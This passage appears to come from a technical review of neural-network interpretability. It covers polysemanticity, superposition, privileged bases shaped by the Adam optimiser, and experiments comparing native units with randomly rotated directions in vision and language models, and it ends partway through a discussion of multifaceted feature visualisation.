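A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has to pass on two features, p and q, which are never negative, and it has two neurons. One computes p + q and the other p + 2q. Both sums are always positive or zero, so the ReLU never removes anything, and the next layer can recover both features exactly:

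q = (p + 2q) − (p + q)
p = 2(p + q) − (p + 2q)

Both neurons respond to both features, although each feature could have had its own neuron. The ReLU makes an axis special only if the data cross its cutoff. If they don't, the layer acts linearly on them and the rotation argument applies again, at least for small rotations.

Polysemantic units therefore don't prove that a network has run out of dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, makes the same point, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were no more features than neurons. The survey also defines polysemanticity more strictly than usual. A neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the network's behaviour for both. Feature visualisation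 can provide evidence only for the first condition.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of artificial features x into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

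h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. When features are often active, the network keeps one per dimension, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. When they are rarely active, it can keep more. A network with two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, keeps all five and spaces them evenly, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

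If the first feature lies along axis one, the two axes read the features as follows:

| Feature | Angle | Reading on axis one | Reading on axis two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Every feature overlaps with its neighbours to the same degree, but axis one looks clean and axis two looks polysemantic. On axis one, feature 1 reads more than three times as high as any other, while axis two has strong readings for features 2 and 3. The difference comes entirely from the pentagon's orientation, which is arbitrary in this network because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity. On an axis halfway between features 1 and 2, both would read 0.81.

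The network recovers each feature by reading along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets every reading except the first to zero, and slightly larger weights can make up for what the bias subtracts from feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their readings are only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 each, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same bias and ReLU, only feature 2 remains. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together.

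Photographs mostly contain one of these features at a time, so the photographs that score highest on axis one would show feature 1. An optimised image isn't limited to one feature, and if it can contain features 1, 2 and 5 at full strength, it scores 1 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 1.62 on axis one, which is higher than feature 1 alone. Multiplying by the cosine doesn't penalise this combination, because the sum of the three features points exactly along axis one. Even an image optimised for a feature's own direction could therefore include unrelated neighbouring features. On axis two, the best image would combine features 2 and 3 and score 1.54.

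*Toy Models of Superposition* also suggests which features might share a unit. In its experiments, features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room, while features that never occurred together were more likely to overlap. GoogLeNet's unit 55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, would fit this pattern, since the two probably don't appear together in many photographs.

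To study a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss. Features now lined up with neurons. Some neurons represented one feature and others several, sometimes in the same network, and neurons with several features became more common as features became rarer. The experiment's weakness is that the task doesn't require the hidden ReLU, so the network tends to work around it, as the two neurons that computed p + q and p + 2q did. A second task, computing absolute values, does require the ReLU, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features lined up with neurons in that task too.

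These networks are tiny and use artificial data, and Elhage and his co-authors say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Inside a layer, an MLP block (a small network that processes each token separately) applies a nonlinearity to each of its neurons, so those neurons form a privileged basis. No such operation acts on the stream's coordinates, so we could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and have essentially the same network.

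In practice, some of the stream's coordinates do stand out. Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times as large as any others, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to explain this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their own 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced values above 6 in magnitude. This would be surprising if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would then have only about 1/√1280, or 3 per cent, of its length along any one coordinate.

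They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but after a random rotation the same activations came out at almost exactly 3. The native axes were therefore special. (A result of 3 on the native axes wouldn't have proved the opposite, because the features themselves might be Gaussian.)

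They then worked through the possible causes:

- **Layer normalisation.** This step rescales the stream and depends slightly on the axes. A version without that dependence left the tails at least as heavy.
- **Rounding in the finished model.** Rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by a tiny amount, less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.
- **Rounding during training.** They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned as well as before. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the tails were still heavy on the axes that the layers used for their computations.

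When every layer had its own rotation, the model again learned equally well and the heavy tails almost disappeared, so the effect seems to come from layers working on shared axes. The main suspected cause that remained was Adam, the optimiser that trains most transformers, though the researchers said they hadn't proved it.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and s for the square of its gradient, and changes the weight by

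−η · m / (√s + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. On the first step, with the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, m/√s is simply the sign of the gradient. A gradient of (3, 1) therefore gives a step proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction from the gradient. If we turn the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0) and follows the gradient exactly. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies every coordinate by the same number, so its path doesn't depend on the axes.

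In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps, so a higher loss with SGD can't explain the difference.

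Other experiments also point to Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that computes its averages on rotated axes, which nearly eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports smaller outliers with a larger ε, which makes Adam behave more like ordinary gradient descent (SGD). It also reports that SGD produced fewer outliers than Adam in an image classifier. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. The copies stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56 per cent.

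Zhang, Maes and colleagues, in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when the weight space is randomly rotated. This is compatible with Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's finding that their rotated models learned as well as before, because they rotated only the activations that pass between the stream and the layers, and left the weights on their usual axes.

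The evidence that Adam makes some coordinates large is therefore strong, although the direct comparison used a small model. A large coordinate may not correspond to a recognisable concept, however, and we can't use kurtosis to tell whether it does.

### Do hard tasks force units to agree?

If native axes matter to the computation, we might expect separately trained networks to arrive at the same ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give conditions under which this must happen. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in one matches a unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Weak alignment allows any rotation, so two networks can be weakly aligned even if their individual units don't match.

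Their first theorem proves that if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity, every unit the task uses in one must have a match in the other. A ReLU's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. If the data cross that point and the next layer gives the unit some weight, the kink affects the next layer's activations. A linear map can't remove it, so the other network must have a kink in the same place, and therefore a matching unit. If the task requires at least 300 used units in a layer of 500, at least 60 per cent of the units match.

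A second theorem assumes only that the networks agree at the final layer. If they are also minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, their units must match in every earlier layer, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. The proof covers ReLU and its smooth version, softplus. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theory to the MLP and attention parts of transformers, but they obtain only weak alignment in the residual stream, which fits the rotation argument.

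It isn't clear that real networks meet these conditions. Theiss, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function with drastically different activations. They also find that certain essential features persist in all these versions, though they may be scaled or duplicated, so the result limits the theory more than it contradicts it. Yamins and Nayebi answer that having many weights doesn't mean having many unused units. They suspect that trained networks use a moderate or high share of their units, but haven't measured it. They also acknowledge that training might favour the exceptional weights, though they see no reason to expect it. Barez and colleagues are more cautious about the evidence that networks converge on the same representations,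 and say recent studies have found it to be fragile.

Even if the theory is right, matching units needn't be monosemantic. Two networks could both have a unit that responds to cats and cars. The minimality condition may make this more likely, since features are most likely to share units when a network has none to spare. Agreement between networks would show that a unit isn't an accident of one training run, but it wouldn't show that the unit represents only one concept.

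### What we should expect to see

The theories lead to different expectations for optimised images and top photographs. Here, "learned directions" are directions fitted to the activations, for example by a sparse autoencoder.

| Theory | Native axes | Random directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special axes | No clearer than random directions | No clearer than native axes | Clearer, if features are directions |
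| Special axes, with one feature per neuron | One feature each | Mixtures | Little improvement on native axes |
| Superposition in a privileged basis | One feature for some neurons, several for others | Usually more mixed | Clearer, but neighbouring features may intrude |
| Axes made special by Adam | A few with very large activations, whose content the theory leaves open | No unusually large coordinates | Possibly close to the large coordinates |
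| Contravariance | Matching units across networks, whether clean or mixed | No match between independent draws | A match is possible after translating the weights from one network to the other |

Readable images from random directions don't rule out special axes. In a layer with 500 channels, a random direction of length 1 has a typical weight of about 0.045 on each channel, but the largest positive weight will usually be around 0.14, three times as much. The search can raise the score mainly through a few channels with large weights, producing a recognisable picture of what they respond to. That picture would describe only a small part of the direction. Photographs ranked near the middle for that direction should be more revealing, because many different channels could have produced their scores.

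Random directions are also at a disadvantage after a ReLU. About half of their weights are negative, but activations can't be, so the closest match an image can produce leaves those channels inactive. The cosine between an activation vector and a typical random direction therefore can't be much more than 0.71, whereas with a native axis it can reach 1. Native axes might look clearer than random directions partly because the network can produce activations that point along them. Measuring before the ReLU, where values can be negative, removes this particular advantage.

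Learned directions that look cleaner than channels would be consistent with superposition but wouldn't establish it. In the example with p + q and p + 2q, a learned direction could isolate p even though the example has only two features in two dimensions. Evidence for superposition would have to show that a layer contains more separate features than dimensions.

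## Experiments that compare native units with random directions

If a layer has no special axes, its channels should be no easier to interpret than directions drawn at random. Researchers first tested this in 2013 by looking at pictures, and later by matching axes with labelled concepts. More recent experiments test whether separately trained networks learn the same axes, which requires no labels.

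### Drawing a direction and rotating a basis

To draw a random direction in a layer with 256 channels, a researcher takes 256 independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution and divides each by the length of the vector they form. The probability of such a vector depends only on its length, so after the division every direction is equally likely.

Comparing whole layers requires 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The Gram–Schmidt procedure produces these by keeping the first random direction, removing from each later one any part that lies along the directions already processed, and rescaling each to length 1. The resulting directions form the rows of a matrix Q, and Qh gives the layer's activations h along the new axes.

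Because a rotation preserves length, it also preserves every distance between activation vectors:

|Qa − Qb| = |Q(a − b)| = |a − b|

Suppose two photographs produce activations of (3, 0) and (0, 4) in a layer with two channels. The distance between these activations is 5. Turning the axes by 30 degrees changes the coordinates to about (2.6, −1.5) and (2, 3.5), but the distance is still 5. The values on the first axis change from 3 and 0 to 2.6 and 2, so that axis no longer separates the two photographs clearly. The layer contains the same information in both cases, so any difference in how readable the axes are must come from the choice of axes.

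A basis can also turn by degrees. In two dimensions, half of a 60-degree rotation is a 30-degree rotation. In more dimensions, a rotation splits into separate turns in planes at right angles to each other, and taking a fraction α of the rotation (written Q^α) multiplies each of those angles by α. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the angles spread roughly evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. The cosine between an axis and its original position is then about sin(πα)/(πα), which gives the following values:

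| Fraction α of the rotation | Cosine with the original axis | Angle from the original axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 26° |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 50° |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 73° |
| 1 | about 0 | about 90° |

Halfway through the rotation, each axis therefore still resembles the channel it started from. If channels are special, their advantage should fade gradually as α rises; otherwise, the rotation should make no difference.

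### Random directions that looked meaningful

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ranked real images instead of optimising inputs. For each unit, they looked for the images x with the highest φ(x) · e, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and e is the unit's own axis. They then repeated the ranking with a random vector v in place of e.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a diagonal straight stroke. The top images for random directions also had strokes in common, such as a loop at the lower left. One unit seemed to respond to either a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom, and one random direction to either a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. The results looked similar in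 a classifier of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between units and random combinations of units, and that the meaning lay in the space as a whole.

The evidence consists of rows of pictures that the researchers captioned themselves. They don't report how many directions looked meaningful, and they didn't ask anyone to caption the rows without knowing which basis they came from. Random directions are also especially likely to look meaningful with digits, because a trained classifier tends to place images of the same digit close together. The images furthest along almost any direction will therefore come from the edge of one or two clusters and look alike, whether or not the network uses that direction.

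### Counting concept detectors

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the same claim with a count in *Network Dissection*. They merged several existing datasets into a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, so they record where in an image a concept appears as well as whether it appears.

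They scored the overlap between each channel's most active regions M (its top 0.5 per cent) and the labelled regions L of each concept:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the intersection over union, which is the area that the channel's marked region and the concept share, divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the dataset. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This is a lenient standard. If the channel marks 1,000 pixels and the concept covers 1,000, an overlap of 77 is enough, because 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. A channel that passed for several concepts kept only the highest-scoring one. Each layer was measured by the number of different concepts with at least one detector, which Bau and colleagues called unique detectors.

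They applied this to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. When they rotated the layer at random, it had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations, and the count dropped more as the degree of rotation, α, increased, as expected if the native axes are special.

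Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. Both networks lost a significant share of their detectors each time. The scene network started with more detectors and lost more.

The experiment shows that random axes match far fewer of the listed concepts than channels do, but the figure of 80 per cent doesn't mean that random directions are 80 per cent less meaningful. A concept disappears from the count if its score falls from 0.05 to 0.035, a loss of less than a third. The count also falls if the rotated axes all detect the same few concepts, even if each axis detects its concept well.

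Native axes are more readable in some networks than in others. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 per cent, compared with about 50.0 for the ordinary network). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they didn't test this. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors at similar accuracy, while going on to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Superposition would predict such an increase, because fewer features have to share a channel in a wider layer. But a wider layer also has more chances to match something on the list, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

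### What a rotation costs the network

A network can work just as well with a rotated layer if the next layer undoes the rotation. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to undo it. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the top of the network from scratch, once with the rotation and once without. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it, so the network could use the rotated axes about as well as the interpretable original ones.

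Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, seem to report the opposite. They took a small image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, rotated one layer, froze it and retrained the layers above. Accuracy fell significantly, and retraining didn't restore it. When they did this to one layer after another, the error grew about as much as if they had never trained those layers.

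The two experiments rotated the activations at different points. Zhou and colleagues rotated the final output of the convolutional layers. The network then applied a weight matrix, which can absorb a rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the activations just before the nonlinearity, so the ReLU set different values to zero than it otherwise would have, and that information was lost before the next layer could correct for the rotation.

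Brown's experiment therefore shows that the native axes matter to the computation, as the theory of privileged bases predicts. The AlexNet experiment shows that readable axes aren't necessary for good performance once the features have been computed. Neither experiment shows what the channels detect.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

If the native axes are special, one might expect two networks trained from different random starting points to find the same ones. Brown and colleagues paired the units of two such networks one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall correlation. They thought agreement might improve in wider networks, but it hardly changed and remained far from 1, even though the widest network had 32 times as many channels as the narrowest. Two untrained networks agreed better than two trained ones, except when the networks were the narrowest tested.

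The agreement rose substantially when the second network started with a few frozen layers copied from the first. Copying two blocks was enough in a modern convolutional network and in a vision transformer. This suggests that early layers influence which axes the later layers use, and that many different bases can work when networks don't share those early layers.

More recent studies instead test whether the native axes agree better than those of rotated versions of the same networks. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues studied vision and hearing, in the brain and in artificial networks. They presented first results at a vision science conference in 2025 and published a full article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures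 and learning objectives, and between brain areas and networks trained on the same sense.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, mention that the brain's selective responses to faces, places and food could plausibly reflect the biological importance of these categories. Image classifiers share axes with the brain but have no biological needs, so biological importance can't be the only reason for such axes. Khosla and colleagues also report practical advantages of the shared axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

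### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the same method to 12 language models from six families. They measured the residual stream and averaged it over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token and any final punctuation mark, because these tokens often had enormous activations that inflated the results.

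To compare two models, they took 627 sentences and recorded how strongly each unit (here, one coordinate of the residual stream) responded to each sentence. The comparison then had three steps:

1. On one part of the sentences, find the axis in model X that correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with each unit in model Y.
2. Keep those pairs and compute their correlations on sentences that played no part in choosing them.
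3. Rotate X and repeat.

Several units in Y may choose the same axis in X, so the models needn't have equal numbers of units.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). It was higher with the native axes in all 12 pairs, each of which compared one reference model with another model. The difference was about as large between two copies of the reference model trained from different random starts as between models from different families, although the two copies correlated more strongly overall (0.30 on the native axes).

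A correlation of 0.27 means that one unit accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in its partner, and random axes did nearly as well. This is not very surprising, because each target unit is matched with the best of hundreds of axes, which will usually correlate with it to some degree even if all the axes are random. The small advantage of native units over random axes is convincing because it is consistent.

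de Varda and colleagues then replaced model Y with recordings of human brain activity and with linguistic features. The brain data came from people reading the same sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel took the place of a unit.

| What the axes had to match | Native score minus random score | Comparisons with a higher native score |
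|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second set of sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of words for the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
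| Ratings of words for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

For each comparison they also searched for the rotation with the highest matching score, using gradient descent from the native axes, and tested the result on held-out data. It beat the native axes for all 12 models on every target, and by a wide margin on every target except the brain data. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic features together did about as well as separate ones, so the advantage didn't depend on fitting new axes to each feature. They call the native axes partially canonical, meaning better than arbitrary axes but well short of the best available.

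The comparison is a little unfair to the native axes because only the best rotation was fitted to training data. It still shows that most of what individual axes could capture about these targets lies along directions other than the native ones.

The advantage of the native axes came mostly from training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random start and the order of their training data, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens. This does not necessarily contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that untrained image classifiers agree better than trained ones, because they measured total agreement, while de Varda and colleagues subtracted the agreement that survives a random rotation. Training could lower total agreement and still increase the advantage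 of the native axes.

According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation than those in language models. They suggest that language may force a model to reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning. The difference could also arise because the language models were measured in the residual stream, where the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi don't predict matching units. The neurons inside a language model's MLP blocks, which the theorems do cover, might show a larger gap between native and random directions. Until someone runs the same test on those neurons, it would be premature to say that language models in general have weaker native axes.

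### Agreement and meaning

de Varda and colleagues distinguish two claims that people tend to run together. One is about convergence: the same axis turns up in separately trained systems. The other is about content: the axis corresponds to something we can interpret, such as number agreement or sentiment. The first can be tested without any idea of what the axes mean.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that cats, cars and trees are independent features that vary equally, and that some units mix two of them in equal parts. The correlation between a unit in network A and a unit in network B is then as follows:

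| Unit in A | Unit in B | Correlation | Does the unit in A have one meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Cats | 1 | Yes |
| Cats and cars | Cats and cars | 1 | No |
| Cats | Cats and cars | 0.71 | Yes |
| Cats and cars | Cars and trees | 0.5 | No |

Perfect agreement is compatible with a thoroughly mixed unit, and a clean unit can agree imperfectly with its nearest counterpart.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found differences of this kind in small artificial networks. They trained pairs of networks, differing only in their random initialisation, to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair mixed features into neurons differently, even the features that both had learned. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

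They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, and compared the dictionary entries instead of the neurons. Agreement rose sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but fell in those with 8, which had fewer features in common. It also rose in the deep layers of real image classifiers. Low agreement between units, like that in Brown's experiment, is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned different concepts, since the networks may have distributed the same concepts differently across their units.

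### Why the early results seemed to conflict

Szegedy and colleagues showed that some random directions look meaningful. Bau and colleagues measured how many concepts a set of random directions covers. These findings are compatible because the rotated AlexNet layer still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. If one random direction in five looked coherent, someone who inspected 20 could expect to find four coherent ones, enough for a figure.

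*Feature Visualization* reconciled the two results in much this way. In the experience of Olah and his co-authors, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do. They gave no rates, and readers can't estimate any from hand-picked pictures. Bau and colleagues reported numbers, at least for one kind of network and one list of concepts.

The studies also judged the directions differently. A person looking at a row of pictures sees only the top-ranked images, while the overlap score uses every region above the threshold, across the entire dataset. Zhou and colleagues describe one axis of a rotated layer that appeared to be an excellent head detector, with top images that looked highly consistent. But its overlap score was lower than that of the best native head detector, because it matched heads less reliably across the whole dataset. Judged by its top images alone,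 as in the 2013 experiment, it would have seemed just as good.

A clear feature visualisation of one channel or one random direction is therefore little evidence about whether the channel axes are special. A fair comparison needs to measure how often each kind of axis is interpretable, and to judge the axes on more than their strongest examples.

### Could the list of concepts favour native axes?

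One objection to Network Dissection is that it scores units only against a list of concepts that people chose. A rotated axis might detect something coherent that the list has no label for, such as a particular curve against a pale background, and it would count as a failure. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from their data won't score well, and their tests with human raters show that the list has gaps. In the first layer of AlexNet, raters accepted labels from the list for only 37 per cent of the units that people could interpret, but accepted descriptions written by people for 82 per cent. In the last convolutional layer, the figures were 71 and 91 per cent.

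The overlap score also puts very common concepts at a disadvantage on any axis. Each channel marks only about 0.5 per cent of the image area, so a concept that covers more than roughly 12.5 per cent of it can't reach a score of 0.04, even if the channel responds to it perfectly.

However, gaps in the list of labels can't explain the result alone. Bau and colleagues drew the rotation without regard to the list, so if coherent concepts, labelled and unlabelled, were spread evenly over all directions, a rotated basis should match the labelled ones about as often as the native basis does. Missing labels could account for the drop only if the channels lined up with concepts people have words for and the rotated axes with concepts they don't. The native axes would then still be special because they match our vocabulary, but we couldn't conclude that the other directions are meaningless.

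Bau and colleagues took most of the labels in their list from existing datasets and filtered them by general rules, such as requiring at least ten sample images. They describe no step that picks concepts to suit AlexNet's channels, which makes that kind of bias less likely. The network's training is a more plausible source of bias. AlexNet learned to name scenes that people had defined, and detecting ovens and beds helps a network tell kitchens from bedrooms. This could explain why AlexNet represents such objects, but not why they should line up with single channels, because the retrained network with the rotated layer named scenes almost equally well.

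The experiments on agreement use no labels, so the choice of words can't easily explain their results. Khosla and colleagues and de Varda and colleagues both found that native axes agree across systems better than rotated ones do. The language-model study provides another check, because people also chose its linguistic features. If human concepts automatically favoured native axes, those axes should have performed best. They did better than random rotations but much worse than a fitted rotation.

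So the reply doesn't successfully defend the view that all directions are alike, but it does give a reason for caution about the 80 per cent figure. That figure measures the loss of nameable concepts, which may be larger than the loss of coherent ones. Measuring the difference would require showing people both rotated axes and channels and letting them describe what they see in their own words. The raters who tested Network Dissection's labels saw only channels.

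## Case studies of units that respond to several things

Many units respond to several kinds of input, known as facets, although a label such as "head detector" implies only one. A single optimised image is a poor guide to what these units respond to, whether the researcher chose a channel, a rotated axis or one of the classifier's outputs. A "grocery store" output, for example, has to respond to rows of vegetables and also to a shopfront seen from the car park, and no ordinary picture shows both well.

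### One image for several facets

The search result depends on how the unit's response grows as a facet fills more of the image. Suppose an image scores 4 when facet A fills it and 3 when facet B does. Let A fill a share s of an image and B the rest.

| How the response grows | Objective | Best image | Does the starting image matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to area | 4s + 3(1 − s) | All A, scoring 4 | No |
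| Quickly at first, so fragments count for a lot | 4√s + 3√(1 − s) | 64% A and 36% B, scoring 5 | No |
| Slowly at first, so only near-complete objects count | 4s² + 3(1 − s)² | All A, scoring 4, with a second peak at all B, scoring 3 | Yes: with less than 43% A, the search ends at B |

In the first case, the image shows only the stronger facet, so a reader can't tell from it that B exists. In the second, the image blends the two facets. In the third, each facet has its own peak, and the starting point determines which one the search reaches.

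Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that ordinary searches blend facets because the objective doesn't specify which one to draw, so different areas of the image develop fragments of different facets. Their method keeps the objective and changes the starting image. For the "grocery store" output of CaffeNet, it works as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs labelled "grocery store" and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the last hidden layer.
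2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Then use t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other, to lay the photographs out on a two-dimensional map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which groups points around ten centres.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, into one blurry image.
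5. Run activation maximisation from that blurry image instead of from noise.

The ten searches maximise the same objective but produce different images. The results included rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. Images for the "bow tie" output showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats.

CaffeNet classified two of the grocery store images as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. This can happen because many training photographs of grocery stores show only rows of fruit, and because the objective was the "grocery store" logit, which can rise without exceeding the logits of other classes.

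The researcher chooses the number of facets, because k-means set to ten clusters returns ten even if the photographs fall into only two kinds. For an output unit, the researcher also selects the photographs by label, so the clusters describe the class at least as much as the unit. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this second problem with hidden units by taking the 1,000 photographs or patches, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most. They clustered these by the activations of the unit's own layer and found several facets per unit at every depth, with more in the higher layers. But each search starts from an average of real photographs, so some of the colour and layout in the final image may come from the photographs rather than the unit.

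### Pushing several images apart

The diversity term that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used in *Feature Visualization*, which rewards several images of one channel for differing, needs no photographs. To measure the difference, they borrowed a tool from artistic style transfer, the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

G(i, j) = Σ h(x, y, i) · h(x, y, j), over all positions x and y

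The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosines between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images. If one image activates only channel 1 and another only channel 2, the cosine is 0, the lowest possible value when activations are never negative. If the second image is the first with its contents moved sideways, the cosine is 1. The term is therefore higher when images differ in texture or in what they contain, but not when they differ only in layout.

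In GoogLeNet, the diversity term separated four curvy patterns for channel 97 of layer mixed4a. Channel 143 of the same layer is the one that first seemed to respond to a dog's head and then to fur. Its plain image had only downward-curving edges, but one of its varied images also had upward-curving ones. Channel 9 of mixed5a, a later layer, produced several kinds of ball. Channel 55 of mixed4e produced cats, foxes and cars.

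Olah and his co-authors warn that the diversity term can add unrelated things, such as eyes, to an image. A feature's absence from an image is therefore better evidence than its presence. A patch of fur without eyes that still activates channel 143 strongly shows that the channel doesn't need eyes, while an extra pair of eyes in another image might come from the diversity term. The term also doesn't split facets where a person would. For channel 9, a person might want footballs in one image and tennis balls in another, but the method doesn't separate them that cleanly. Clustering photographs separates facets better, but it can't show how the unit would respond to inputs unlike those in the dataset.

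### One broad concept or a mixture

Olah and his co-authors treated the ball channel as a mostly coherent idea and the cat, fox and car channel as a strange mixture. Most people would agree, partly because English has a word for balls but none for cats, foxes and cars taken together. The lack of a word isn't evidence that cats, foxes and cars have no property in common.

A better test is to predict how the unit will respond to new objects. If a single property explains everything that activates the unit, it should respond to new objects with that property but not to objects without it, even ones that closely resemble the top examples in other ways. A ball detector, for example, should respond to a kind of ball that doesn't appear in any of its top photographs. If the unit responds to a true mixture, it can only be described by a list of the things that activate it, which doesn't help predict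 what else will.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace this judgement with a number. For each channel of a ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and described each patch by its vector in the image-and-caption network CLIP. They divided the patches into between two and five clusters and computed three scores:

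- S measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the patch's own cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other one. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.75.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the photographs, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
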